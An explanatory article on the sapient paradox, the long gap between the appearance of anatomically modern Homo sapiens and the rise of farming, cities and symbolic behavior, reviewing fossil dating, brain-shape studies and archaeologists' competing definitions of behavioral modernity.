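# The Sapient Paradox: Why Modern Behavior Came So Long After Modern Anatomy

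## The puzzle and the terms it is stated in

The sapient paradox is the long delay between the appearance of our species, *Homo sapiens*, and the beginning of the way of life that most people now lead. People whose skeletons were much like ours lived in Africa about 200,000 years ago. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, and cities and writing came thousands of years later. Our species, with roughly the bodies and perhaps the brains we have now, lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of its existence.

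The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew named the problem, which he first posed in 1996. In an undated interview with Edge, an online magazine, he imagined a visitor from space comparing the *Homo sapiens* hunter-gatherers of 30,000 years ago with the earlier kinds of human who hunted 50,000 or 100,000 years ago. Renfrew doubted that the visitor would pick out the newer group, which had no pyramids or temples, as the clever one, at least without studying both groups very closely.

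Anatomically modern humans are *Homo sapiens* whose skeletons fall within, or close to, the range of living people. Behavioral modernity is the set of behaviors, such as symbol use, planning and varied technology, that archaeologists treat as signs that people lived as recent humans do. Archaeologists disagree about which behaviors belong in the set. The lag is the time between modern anatomy and some stated behavioral milestone. It matters only because capacity, meaning what a mind or a population could do under favorable conditions, can differ from what that mind or population does. For example, a child born 40,000 years ago may have had every ability that reading requires without ever seeing a written word.

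### Renfrew's two phases

Renfrew (2006) divided human evolution into two phases in *Becoming Human*, a lecture he gave to the British Academy in October 2005. In the speciation phase, our species took form through genetic and cultural change together. By the end of this phase, people made tools and controlled fire. Renfrew inferred that they could also speak and had a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others feel and intend. In the tectonic phase, genes changed little while people built new ways of life. Renfrew took the name from the Greek word for carpenter because the phase's developments were things people constructed, including villages, money and the idea of property.

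His argument for drawing the line there rests on genetics. Mothers pass mitochondrial DNA, a small separate part of the genome, to their children. Mutations build up in it at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two living people indicates how long ago they shared an ancestor in the female line. Such comparisons placed the origin of the species in Africa and its main dispersal from there at 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. The descendants of those who left settled Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas, and lost touch with one another. Yet they all have the same capacity for language, which Renfrew thought hard to explain unless their ancestors had it before they separated. He concluded that a child born today would differ very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. On this view, genetic change cannot have produced villages, cities and writing.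 The separate origins of farming in western Asia, China and Central America, among peoples who had long been apart, support his case.

However, the argument applies only from the dispersal onward, so it gives no reason to think that people 200,000 years ago had the same minds as the people who left Africa. Evidence for that has to come from skeletons, or from the tools and ornaments themselves. Renfrew also used different starting points, which greatly changes the size of the puzzle. In a passage from his 2007 book *Prehistory*, quoted in Antonello's *On the Possibility of an 'Astronomical Perspective' in the Study of Human Evolution* (2013), he exclaimed at a lag of 30,000 years between the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe 40,000 years ago and farming 10,000 years ago. By 2013 he was counting from the origin of the species. *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the abstract of a talk he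 gave that year at CARTA, a research center for human origins, puts the genetic basis of humankind at 200,000 years ago, which makes the wait about six times as long.

He also moved the start of the tectonic phase. In the lecture, it begins with the dispersal from Africa, directly after the first phase, and the puzzle is why the building went so slowly for its first 40,000 years or more. In the later version, it begins about 10,000 years ago. This is how the psychologist Merlin Donald understood Renfrew's keynote article in a 2008 special issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. In his review of that issue, *The sapient paradox*, Donald (2009) described a gap of "well over 50 000 years" between the two phases. CARTA's abstract of the 2013 talk also describes Renfrew as asking why the tectonic phase is only 10,000 years old.

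With the early start, the boats and cave paintings that people made after leaving Africa are the first products of the tectonic phase, but with the late start they fall into the waiting period and count for little. Donald asked why the phase should not begin with the first boats or the first painted caves, and thought that the approach to modernity would then look more gradual. In *Where we came from*, a review of *Prehistory*, Wearden (2008) found the transition between the phases the weakest part of Renfrew's account. Renfrew's own answer was that settled village life changed how people thought by giving them new ways of engaging with material things.

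On either dating, the changes of the tectonic phase came about through learning, and above all through cumulative culture, which is knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. One of Renfrew's examples is coinage, which appeared in the Aegean in the sixth century BC. To make and use coins, people needed to know how to work metal, and they needed shared ideas of property, of weight as something measurable and of gold or silver as valuable. Each of these had its own long history. Renfrew also noted that later generations sometimes lost what earlier ones had worked out, and that the cave art of France and Spain lasted for thousands of years and then disappeared.

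### Periods and dates

Archaeologists name the periods of prehistory mostly after stone tools. The Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, runs from nearly 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, researchers working at European sites had agreed by the 1920s to split it into Lower, Middle and Upper parts, the Lower being the oldest. The Upper Paleolithic, from roughly 50,000 to 12,000 years ago in Eurasia, is the period of blades, ornaments and cave art. The Neolithic, the period of the first farming villages, came later.

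Africa has its own sequence of periods, in which the Middle Stone Age began roughly 300,000 years ago and ended between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago, depending on the place. Most of the early history of *Homo sapiens* falls within it. The difference between the African and European schemes has shaped the debate. *Homo sapiens* had already lived in Africa with Middle Stone Age tools for a very long time before reaching Europe. But because the species arrived in Europe close to the start of the Upper Paleolithic, it was easy to suppose that it had brought the new behavior with it.

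Geologists divide the same stretch of time by climate. The Pleistocene was the epoch of ice ages. The Holocene, which is warmer and more stable, began about 11,700 years ago and continues today.

Most of the dates below are Renfrew's. The dates for pigments and shell ornaments, and the earlier date for the engravings, come from Tattersall's *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019). The date of the hand stencil comes from Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026).

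| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| About 200,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* live in Africa |
| About 100,000 | People in Africa mix ochre, an iron-rich mineral, into pigments and pierce seashells for ornaments |
| 80,000 to 70,000 | People at Blombos Cave in South Africa engrave patterns on ochre |
| At least 67,800 | Someone leaves a hand stencil in a cave on Sulawesi, Indonesia |
| 60,000 to 50,000 | The main dispersal from Africa takes place |
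| About 40,000 | *Homo sapiens* live in Europe, with new blade tools and ornaments |
| More than 30,000 | Painters work in the Chauvet cave in France |
| About 11,700 | The Holocene begins |
| About 11,000 | People settle in villages in western Asia and soon take up farming |
| Just under 6,000 | The first cities grow up in Mesopotamia |
| About 5,000 | People in Mesopotamia and Egypt are writing |

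Some of these dates are hard to reconcile. If *Homo sapiens* made the Sulawesi stencil, some of the species had reached Indonesia before the period Renfrew gave for the main dispersal. Tattersall puts the expansion from Africa earlier, at around 70,000 years ago. New finds shift such dates by thousands of years, which matters a good deal for the order of events around the dispersal but hardly changes the time between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers.

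### Three lags

Writers on the paradox often speak of a single delay but mean different ones. Counting from 200,000 years ago, people took about 100,000 years to leave the first symbolic objects, such as beads, whose use seems to have depended on a shared meaning. The Upper Paleolithic pattern, in which ornaments, varied tools and images occur together over wide areas, took 150,000 to 160,000 years to appear. Farming began after about 189,000 years, and cities appeared after about 194,000.

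Skills pass from older people to younger ones, so it helps to have these figures in generations as well. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates the average generation at 26.9 years. The mix of new mutations in a child's DNA varies with the ages of the father and mother. The researchers measured that relationship in 1,247 Icelandic families, then applied it to 25.3 million genetic variants whose approximate age they knew.

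If a generation is 27 years, the first symbolic objects appeared about 3,700 generations after modern anatomy, and the Upper Paleolithic pattern between 5,600 and 5,900 generations after it. Farming began after 7,000 generations and cities after about 7,200. Only about 400 generations separate the first farmers from people alive now. These counts are rough, because the 27-year average has a standard error of 3.4 years. For the ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians, Wang and colleagues estimated much shorter generations of 20 to 21 years over the whole period, which would raise the counts by nearly a third.

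The lags need to be considered separately because an explanation of one may not explain another. A cold and unstable climate might have kept people from farming, but it is hard to see how it would have kept them from stringing shells. A genetic change in the brain 50,000 years ago could in principle explain the Upper Paleolithic, but it would have come too late to explain the ornaments of 100,000 years ago, and it would not explain why another 39,000 years passed before anyone farmed.

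### Three premises

The paradox can be written out as three claims:

1. The biology of our species was complete early, by 200,000 years ago or at the latest by the dispersal from Africa.
2. That biology has changed little since.
3. Human behavior changed greatly, and did so late.

The three claims are consistent with one another. They become puzzling if one also expects people to use an ability fairly soon after acquiring it. Renfrew did not think they must. According to Wearden's summary of *Prehistory*, having a capacity does not determine how people use it. If any of the three claims is false, there is less of a puzzle, and researchers have disputed all three.

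The claim that human biology was complete early is open to question. The people found at Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco, had faces like those of *Homo sapiens*, but according to the 2023 review *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, their braincases were still long and lacked the high rounded vault of living people. An article in *American Scientist* goes further and argues that it is a mistake to divide prehistoric *Homo sapiens* into "archaic" and "modern" people at all. If so, it is unclear which event should mark the start of the delay between modern anatomy and modern behavior.

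Opposition to the second claim comes mainly from genetics. MIT Technology Review's *Our Past Within Us* (2008), a profile of Renfrew, compares his view with the work of the anthropologist John Hawks. Hawks and his colleagues searched the genomes of living people for gene variants that occur together more often than expected by chance, a sign that natural selection has recently spread one of them. They reported recent selection on more than 1,800 genes and argued that human evolution had sped up over the past 40,000 years, especially the past 10,000. Many of the variants seem to affect digestion or disease resistance, though some affect signaling in the brain. More cautious geneticists doubted both the acceleration and the dating of particular variants. A 2025 paper, *The cost of language*, goes further than Hawks on the brain, proposing that the wiring of the forebrain underwent rapid genetic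 change within the last 30,000 years.

Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, report that researchers now almost universally reject the idea that behavior changed in a sudden revolution in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Many of the supposedly new behaviors, including the use of body pigments and jewelry, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. They would appear in a region, last a while, vanish, and then appear again, presumably because people had reinvented them. Settled life may also have taken longer to develop than the dates for farming suggest, since Antonello points to pottery in China from 20,000 years ago, which hunter-gatherers probably made. Donald thought that Renfrew had undervalued what people achieved before farming, but he accepted Renfrew's central observation that cultural and technological change accelerated dramatically about 10,000 years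 ago.

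## When human anatomy became modern

Many accounts place the beginning of modern anatomy about 200,000 years ago. That figure comes largely from one skeleton found at Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, which researchers long dated to about 195,000 years ago. They have since revised that date, and have also found that the people of Jebel Irhoud, who had modern faces but long braincases, lived much earlier. The start of the lag between modern anatomy and modern behavior therefore depends on which part of the body one measures.

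Living people have a small face set back under the forehead, a chin, and a high, rounded braincase. In *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, Scerri, Thomas and colleagues (2018) argued that these features emerged piecemeal, and that the full set appeared only between about 100,000 and 40,000 years ago. The evidence is thin. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) counted only eight African sites with possible early modern fossils from about 350,000 to 130,000 years ago, most of them hard to date or classify.

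### Jebel Irhoud, Omo Kibish and Herto

Mining exposed the site of Jebel Irhoud in 1960, and a nearly complete skull was found there the following year. Researchers at first thought it belonged to an African Neanderthal who had lived about 40,000 years ago. New excavations began in 2004. The main bone layer held the remains of at least five people. In *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) compared them with Neanderthals, other early humans and recent people. The shape of the faces is well within the range of recent people. The teeth are large but modern in form, and a child's teeth had developed at close to today's pace. However, the braincase is long and low, and the one adult jaw is very large and lacks a fully formed chin.

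Richter, Grün and colleagues (2017), in *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, dated the site from flint tools that had lain in or near a fire. Buried flint slowly stores energy from natural radiation, and fire releases it. When a laboratory heats the flint again, the energy stored since the fire comes out as light. The age can be calculated from the amount of light and the radiation the flint received each year, which the team measured by leaving 47 radiation meters in the deposits. Six flints from the layer with the bones gave an average age of 315,000 years, give or take 34,000. A tooth from the child's jaw, dated by a different method, gave 286,000 years. An earlier team had dated the same child to only 160,000 years ago, but had estimated the radiation from a small soil sample of uncertain origin.

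The new date is much better supported but still imprecise. Richter and colleagues give a 95% range of 383,000 to 247,000 years ago, a span about twelve times as long as the period since farming began.

The main specimen from Omo Kibish, Omo I, has two traits that specialists accept as clearly modern, a tall braincase and a chin. The bones lay about 1.4 meters below a thick bed of volcanic ash, so they must be older than the ash. The ash grains were too fine to date directly, so Vidal and colleagues compared their chemistry with deposits near Ethiopian volcanoes and matched them to a large eruption of Shala, about 350 kilometers to the northeast. Near the volcano, the same eruption had left crystals large enough for argon dating, which relies on the slow decay of potassium into argon. The crystals were 233,000 years old, plus or minus 22,000 years.

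The old date came from lumps of pumice in a separate outcrop, which researchers had assigned to a layer slightly below the bones. Stewart, a researcher who commented on the new date for the online magazine Inverse, pointed out that at the younger end of its margin of error, Omo I is only 10,000 to 15,000 years older than previously thought. But the new date is a minimum, and Vidal and colleagues had no reliable maximum. A second skull from Omo Kibish, Omo 2, has a much less modern braincase than Omo I, with a shape between those of two Jebel Irhoud skulls. Hublin and colleagues considered it an open question whether the two Omo individuals lived at the same time.

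The skulls from Herto, also in Ethiopia, belonged to an adult and a child of six or seven. The adult had a high braincase but also a large face, a strong brow ridge and a heavily built back of the skull. Some researchers assigned the Herto people to a separate subspecies, *Homo sapiens idaltu*, because they fall outside the range of recent humans. The sandstone that held the bones contains volcanic fragments about 160,000 years old, so it must be younger than that. Researchers matched the ash above the sandstone to a bed at Konso, about 800 kilometers away, which lies under an ash 155,000 years old. That puts the Herto people at about 160,000 to 155,000 years ago. Vidal and colleagues could not check the match because their Konso sample had no volcanic glass left, but their own dates for the Konso bed are consistent with the match.

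The end of the transition to modern anatomy is hard to date, like its beginning. *Homo sapiens* brow ridges were still shrinking long after Herto. According to *A morphological analysis of the modern human frontal bone from Hahnöfersand, Germany*, half of a sample of Upper Paleolithic people had brows like those of people from the past 11,700 years. The other half had more prominent brows, closer to those of a skull from Qafzeh, in Israel, that is about 95,000 years old. A strict definition of modern anatomy based on the brow would therefore exclude some people whom archaeologists count as modern.

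### Brain size and brain shape

If the lag involves unused mental capacity, the brain matters more than features like the chin. Brains do not fossilize, but the inside of the braincase preserves their size and approximate shape. Researchers scan a skull to make a digital cast of the cavity, called an endocast.

The human brain reached modern size very early. The people of Jebel Irhoud had endocasts of around 1,400 milliliters, within today's range, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). But size does not distinguish our species from Neanderthals. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,415 milliliters for 25 adult Neanderthals, so dating modern anatomy by brain size alone would count them as modern.

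Brain shape points to a much later date. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared endocasts from 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* with those from 89 living people, eight Neanderthals and ten members of older human species. They measured the shape of each endocast using hundreds of matching points across its surface. The older the *Homo sapiens* skull, the longer and flatter its endocast tended to be. Over time, the parietal area, toward the upper back of the brain, and the cerebellum, on its underside, had bulged outward. Only skulls less than 35,000 years old had the fully rounded shape of living people. The team concluded that this shape became established between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

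That range is wide because the sample has a gap of nearly 80,000 years. According to Science News' *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more*, three of the skulls were from the earliest period, including the two from Jebel Irhoud, four were 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the other 13 were between about 36,000 and 8,000 years old. The study therefore gives good evidence that the shape changed, but it can't easily distinguish a steady change from a quick one at some point within the gap.

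In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his own account of the work, Neubauer proposed dropping the term "anatomically modern." By his standard, neither the Jebel Irhoud people nor those who lived at Skhul and Qafzeh, in Israel, about 100,000 years ago were anatomically modern, although hardly anyone objects to using the term for the Israeli fossils.

Neubauer also thought the rounding reflected a change in how the brain develops. Babies today are born with rather long brains that become round within a few months, while much of the brain's wiring is forming. Ancient DNA offers some support, since genes involved in early brain development changed in our lineage. Still, he accepted that a change in the brain's shape need not mean a change in what it could do.

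### A change in the brain or in the face

The braincase has to fit the face and the base of the skull as well as the brain, so its shape could change while the brain stayed the same. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, found a way to separate the brain's influence from that of the face and skull base. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, around the time the first permanent molars come in, but the face and skull base keep growing until adulthood. If early *Homo sapiens* had differently shaped brains, their children's endocasts should already differ from those of children today, but if the face was responsible, the difference should appear mainly later.

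Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the Herto skulls and compared them with children and adults from Skhul and Qafzeh, 125 recent skulls and a range of other fossils. The fossil children's endocasts (casts of the inside of the braincase) were at the edge of the range for living children but not significantly different from them (p = 0.36). The fossil adults' endocasts did differ significantly from those of living adults (p = 0.002). Early people also had larger faces relative to their brains, and this proportion accounted for 46% of the variation in endocast shape across the sample. The team inferred that brains like ours existed by at least 160,000 years ago. They think faces later shrank, perhaps because people ate softer food or needed less air, and that this made the braincase rounder. Skulls changed in a similar way, though less strongly, when people took up farming.

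Neubauer had already answered an earlier version of this argument by arguing that the Jebel Irhoud people had modern faces and large brains long before the braincase became round, so a modern face could not have caused the rounding. But those faces were modern in shape, and Zollikofer and colleagues attribute the rounding mainly to the face's size. They found that the face had shrunk greatly over the past 160,000 years, while its shape had changed only moderately. Neubauer's reply doesn't rule out this shrinking as the cause.

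The three fossil children are good evidence against a large change in the brain after Herto, since a difference that arises around birth should be visible by age six. But such a small sample could easily miss a modest difference. Even after the team corrected for the proportions of face and brain, the Herto and Qafzeh adults remained outside the modern range (p = 0.01), so face size does not fully explain how they differ from modern humans. The team also had no data from Jebel Irhoud. A brain much like ours 160,000 years ago is therefore plausible, but the same claim about 315,000 years ago rests on little evidence besides brain size.

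### One population or several

Researchers also disagree about where modern anatomy evolved, and this affects whether a starting date exists. On the older view, *Homo sapiens* arose in one region of Africa and spread from there. The starting date would then be when that happened, even if nobody yet knew it precisely.

Scerri and colleagues proposed instead that the species formed from several populations spread across Africa. Deserts and forests separated these populations for thousands of years at a time, but they occasionally met and interbred. The theory explains why early skulls from opposite ends of the continent have odd mixtures of traits and do not show a steady progression toward the anatomy of people today. Robert Foley, an evolutionary researcher at Cambridge who had no part in the Jebel Irhoud work, similarly described to Nature Middle East (2017) a mosaic of populations in Africa,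 from which one form became predominant tens of thousands of years later.

On this account, a modern face might arise in one population and a rounder braincase in another, with interbreeding slowly combining them. There would be no first modern population. Researchers could still date a particular trait in a particular place, but calling one of those dates the origin of modern anatomy would be a convention. Hublin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from fossils, which they saw as showing continuous change from Jebel Irhoud to living people. They argued that any sharp boundary around "modern" anatomy depends on gaps in the fossil record.

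Meneganzin, Pievani and Manzi (2022), in *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens*, defended a modified single origin. They accept that linked populations with mixed traits came first, but argue that the round braincase then appeared fairly quickly in one isolated group, which spread across Africa and interbred with the others. They reason that new vertebrate species usually form in isolation, and that a round braincase required such a thorough change in development that it is unlikely to have happened often. They also object that the rival model is hard to refute, because adjusting how much the populations interbred can make it fit almost any evidence. As a test, they suggest checking whether equally early round skulls turn up in widely separated parts of Africa. So far the best early candidates are from the east.

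Their case depends heavily on the braincase, so the work on the Herto children could weaken it. If smaller faces caused much of the rounding, the new shape would not have needed a rare reorganization of the brain, and it could have developed in several places as diets changed. Neubauer's gradual trend is also evidence against a sudden origin, though there are too few skulls to rule one out.

Newer genetic studies suggest that modern humans descend from more than one ancestral population, but they differ on how deeply those populations were divided. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023) tested different population histories against the genomes of living people, including 44 Nama people from southern Africa. The histories that fitted best had two or more slightly different ancestral populations, which exchanged genes over hundreds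 of thousands of years. In these histories, the earliest split among today's populations came 120,000 to 135,000 years ago. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) inferred a much longer separation, with two populations splitting about 1.5 million years ago and merging about 300,000 years ago. In their model, one of the two supplied roughly 80% of the ancestry of everyone now alive.

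That merger falls close to the age of Jebel Irhoud, but it doesn't show when modern anatomy began, because the model dates a mixing of populations and contains no information about their faces or braincases. Neither study settles the argument over a single origin, since Meneganzin and colleagues also begin with linked populations. They propose a later, local change in the skull, and only better-dated fossils are likely to show whether it happened.

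### How much the starting date matters

The length of the lag varies nearly thirteenfold depending on which anatomical feature marks its start. If it ended when farming began, about 11,000 years ago, it lasted 304,000 years counting from the faces of Jebel Irhoud, 315,000 years ago. Counting from Herto, 160,000 years ago, where Zollikofer and colleagues see a brain like ours, it lasted 149,000 years. Counting from 35,000 years ago, when the rounded braincase was certainly in place, it lasted 24,000 years.

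If modern behavior is dated from an earlier milestone, it can even precede modern anatomy. People were piercing shells for ornaments about 100,000 years ago, 215,000 years after Jebel Irhoud but 65,000 years before the latest date for the rounded braincase. If the braincase did take its final form that late, people evidently didn't need it to make and wear beads.

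## What counts as modern behavior

Beads can mark the end of the lag only if making them counts as modern behavior, and archaeologists disagree about what counts. Under one definition proposed since the late 1980s, modern behavior began about 40,000 years ago, but under another, our species may always have had it.

Living people provide a check on any definition, since all of them are behaviorally modern. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes examined near-complete records of the belongings of three present-day African forager groups to see how much would survive in the ground. The groups own few things, perhaps because they move camp often. Excluding traded materials, few of their objects have parts that are likely to last. Tools for preparing food or working materials are the most likely to have such parts. An archaeologist digging up their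 camps in the distant future would find very little evidence of symbols.

The archaeologist Steven Mithen thought it unlikely that people would express themselves in perishable materials without also doing so in bone and stone. These groups are evidence against that, but there are only three of them, and traded goods may have replaced durable things their ancestors made. The groups also use considerably different materials, so some would leave more evidence than others for reasons unrelated to their minds.

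### Lists of traits

Early definitions of modern behavior were lists of traits, which archaeologists first drew up from Upper Paleolithic sites in Europe (Meneganzin and Currie 2022, *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*). The lists typically included blades, tools made of several parts, worked bone and ivory, long-distance exchange, musical instruments, ornaments and art. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds specialized hunting and the use of food from rivers and the sea. Archaeologists tended to assume that the traits had arrived together.

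These lists work well in Europe, where Upper Paleolithic sites differ plainly from earlier ones, but elsewhere they leave out people who should count. People reached Australia at least 42,000 years ago, which required a sea crossing. Yet according to American Scientist, early *Homo sapiens* fossils there are found with stone tools of Lower or Middle Paleolithic types. Judged by their tools alone, these people would not count as modern. The three African forager groups would probably fail too if archaeologists had only their remains to study.

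In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued against the idea that modern behavior arose suddenly across the Old World 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. They proposed identifying modern behavior by four abilities: abstract thinking, planning in depth, innovation in technology and ways of living, and symbolic behavior. They then matched each ability to many kinds of finds from the African Middle Stone Age. Listing abilities was better than listing objects, because people in different places can show the same ability through different objects.

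They argued that modern behavior came with the species itself. If so, its traces should build up gradually in Africa from the time *Homo sapiens* evolved there, and no later change in the brain is needed to explain them. The early African pigments and ornaments fit this argument. *The Prehistory of the Mind* points out that the African innovations did not all appear at the same time, so they do not show that the revolution simply happened earlier and farther south.

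The four-part list has its own local bias. The archaeologist Francesco d'Errico objected that McBrearty and Brooks had still taken their evidence mainly from one region, without comparing a wide range of human societies. Some critics also suspect that the gradual build-up is partly an effect of the method, because the list mixes African traits with European ones. If traits from two separate histories are combined, their first appearances will be spread over time even if neither history was gradual. The three forager groups might do a little better on this list than on the European ones, since some of their tools would last and could show planning, but their symbolic behavior would still be nearly invisible.

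Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean raised four objections to trait lists in 2003:

1. Archaeologists took the traits from particular sites and periods, so the lists best identify people who lived as the people at those sites did.
2. Many traits are ambiguous. People may start fishing or catching small animals because their numbers have grown and food is short, without having gained any new ability.
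3. Nobody had properly explained why some of the traits required a modern mind. Seasonal movement was on the lists, but some animals move with the seasons too, and living people vary widely in whether they do.
4. Some materials survive much better than others. Bone and antler decay quickly near the equator, so a lack of bone tools there may reflect only the conditions in the soil.

A better list could in principle meet the first three objections. The fourth applies to any definition that relies on finding particular objects, including the one Henshilwood and Marean preferred.

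### Symbols as the single test

Henshilwood and Marean recommended concentrating on the use of symbols, a feature many archaeologists accepted as crucial. They equated modern human behavior with "fully symbolic sapiens behaviour." The usual evidence is engravings, pierced shells and ochre worked into pigment. Henshilwood later stressed that people had to be using symbols to organize their dealings with one another, not merely be capable of it. Under this definition, people who could have used symbols but did not were not yet behaviorally modern, so the definition allows modern behavior to appear later than the capacity for it.

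Using symbols as the single test of modern behavior avoids the arbitrary mixture of a long list, and the choice has a rationale, since language and social institutions depend on shared meanings. But Meneganzin and Currie argue that it repeats an old mistake. Archaeologists chose symbols largely because they had found them with *Homo sapiens*, so *Homo sapiens* predictably passes the test. When pigments or ornaments turn up with Neanderthals, some researchers change the standard and dismiss the finds as ambiguous.

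The three forager groups do worst on this test. They have rich symbolic lives, but the belongings most likely to survive are their everyday tools. A lack of symbols at an ancient site is therefore weak evidence that the people there didn't use them.

### From object to symbol

The opposite error is also possible, since an excavator who finds a shell with a hole in it still has to show that it was a symbol. Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026), in *Symbolism Without Symbols*, set out the usual reasoning in three steps:

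1. The object has no obvious practical use, so it is an ornament.
2. Ornaments are symbols, so the object is a symbol.
3. Symbols are evidence of symbolic behavior, so the people who made it behaved symbolically.

Researchers often conclude that every member of a species could do what the maker of a find did. Kuipers and his co-authors consider this reasoning unsound. They borrow a standard from the linguist Rudolf Botha, who held that any theory linking a find to a conclusion about behavior must be testable, supported by evidence and not made up for the case at hand.

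The first step can fail because a practical use is easy to overlook. Ochre is a standard example of a symbolic material, but Stibbard-Hawkes notes suggestions that people used it as camouflage, insect repellent or glue.

Kuipers and his co-authors think the second step is the weakest. They rely on a distinction drawn by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). An icon stands for something by resembling it, as a drawing of a house does. An index is physically or causally connected to what it indicates, as smoke is to fire. A symbol stands for something only because people have agreed that it does, as a dove stands for peace.

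A bead could easily be an index. If members of a group regularly wear a certain kind of bead at gatherings, the bead indicates membership because of that habit, and nobody needs to have given it a meaning. People today wear lipstick and most jewelry to look attractive or to show status. A wedding ring, by contrast, has an agreed meaning. To show that an ancient bead also had one, an archaeologist would need to know what it stood for and what convention gave it that meaning, and neither can be recovered. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying how an object refers rather than what it refers to. Kuipers and colleagues reply that this assumes the object refers to anything at all.

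Archaeologists' criteria for symbolic behavior have also been applied to other animals. A chimpanzee named Julie began putting a blade of grass in her ear for no apparent practical reason. Others in her group copied her, and the habit outlasted her. Sperm whales belong to clans with different call patterns, which seem to mark membership. Both cases meet common criteria, such as being arbitrary and local, yet few archaeologists would accept the chimpanzee's grass as a symbol. *All that glitters is not gold* (2025), a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes, makes a similar point with "primate art" and uses the term "false symbols" for objects that seem special because they have no practical use but are not symbolic.

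Archaeologists could respond by tightening the criteria. Coolidge, Overmann and Wynn (2024) complain in *On the problem of the interpretation of symbols and symbolism in archaeology* that researchers have called almost any form from any period symbolic, and they want a definition based on current theories of cognition. Kuipers and colleagues would go further and set the concept aside wherever nothing connects the objects with symbols known from history. They would instead trace changes in how people made and used ornaments.

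Their argument shows that beads do not prove symbol use, though Kuipers and colleagues accept that the beads may have been symbols. The argument is weaker against pictures and carvings. A carved human face resembles a face, so one can tell that it represents something without knowing any lost convention. Even a bead that was only an index shows that someone took the trouble to make a thing for other people to see, so it can still serve as a milestone for the lag, provided that the milestone is the first ornaments. Conclusions about language or abstract thought would need separate evidence.

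### Variability and the range of known foragers

The archaeologist John Shea argues for dropping the idea of behavioral modernity and measuring behavioral variability instead, meaning how widely people's ways of doing things differ. He considers modernity hard to test because people either have it or lack it, which leaves nothing to measure.

In American Scientist, Shea recorded which of five broad methods of working stone were present at eastern African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old. The methods ranged in complexity from striking flakes off a pebble to making tiny geometric pieces that people could fit into arrows or sickles. He found that methods came and went, and that variety was wide throughout the period. If modern behavior had arrived late, one might instead expect the range of methods to have grown steadily or jumped at some point.

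Recent people's stone tools are more varied still, and include ground and polished edges that do not appear in the African sample. Shea pointed out that no anthropologist explains differences among recent people's tools by differences in how far they have evolved, and saw no reason to treat ancient *Homo sapiens* differently. His approach also handles the three forager groups fairly well, because a group with few lasting possessions adds another way of living to the range instead of failing a test. However, the measurements would leave out most of what makes that way of life distinctive.

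Researchers measuring variability must decide what to count, and Meneganzin and Currie think this could bring back the problems of trait lists. Counting kinds of stone tool is especially unreliable, according to *The Prehistory of the Mind*. Two tools may differ because they were designed for different jobs, or only because one was made of poorer rock or had been worked further. Shea's five methods are broad enough to avoid much of this problem, but that breadth means they would miss many real changes. Shea himself called the scheme crude, and noted that people in rural eastern Africa still strike flakes from pebbles. His result is good evidence against a revolution in basic stoneworking, but it provides little evidence about ornaments or social life.

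The philosopher Kim Sterelny suggested a simpler definition to Meneganzin and Currie, under which people were behaviorally modern if their way of life fell within the range ethnographers have recorded among foragers. The three African groups automatically meet this definition, and it doesn't use any region's archaeology as the standard. It also fits Sterelny's wider view, quoted by Stibbard-Hawkes, that modernity is a "collective capacity to retain and upgrade rich systems of information and technique." Because that capacity depends on social organization, a population could gain or lose it without any change in people's brains. In *Artifacts, Symbols, Thoughts*, Sterelny (2017) contrasts this kind of view with the older assumption that changes in objects reflect advances in cognition fairly directly.

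The criterion is much harder to apply to the distant past, because archaeologists have only remains to compare. Some recorded foragers would leave hardly any lasting symbols, so an ancient camp without symbols could belong to people well within the range. The criterion could also wrongly exclude people. Ethnographers have observed foragers only in the Holocene, and some Ice Age people may have had the same abilities but lived in ways that no recent group does.

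### Looking for a dividing line

Meneganzin and Currie think much of this debate rests on what they call a Rubicon expectation, after the river Caesar crossed to start a civil war. Researchers expect a clear line between modern and earlier behavior, choose a find to mark it, and then look for who crossed it first. When older African finds undermined the idea of a revolution in Europe 40,000 years ago, some researchers kept the revolution but moved it to southern Africa, 80,000 to 60,000 years ago. An unexpectedly early bead then attracts great attention because it moves the line. But there may be no such line if traits appeared at different times in different places and sometimes vanished again.

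Meneganzin and Currie describe what happened to the study of modern behavior as investigative disintegration, in which researchers learn so much about the thing they set out to explain that it no longer looks like one thing and needs a different kind of explanation. Archaeologists started with what seemed to be a sudden package of new behavior in Europe, and a single sudden cause, such as a mutation affecting the brain, was a natural explanation. The record now looks scattered and interrupted, which such a cause explains much less well. A mutation that had spread through the species would not explain why people stopped making beads and later started again. The main question becomes why innovations eventually lasted and accumulated, and the answers are more likely to involve how people learned from one another and how many were in contact.

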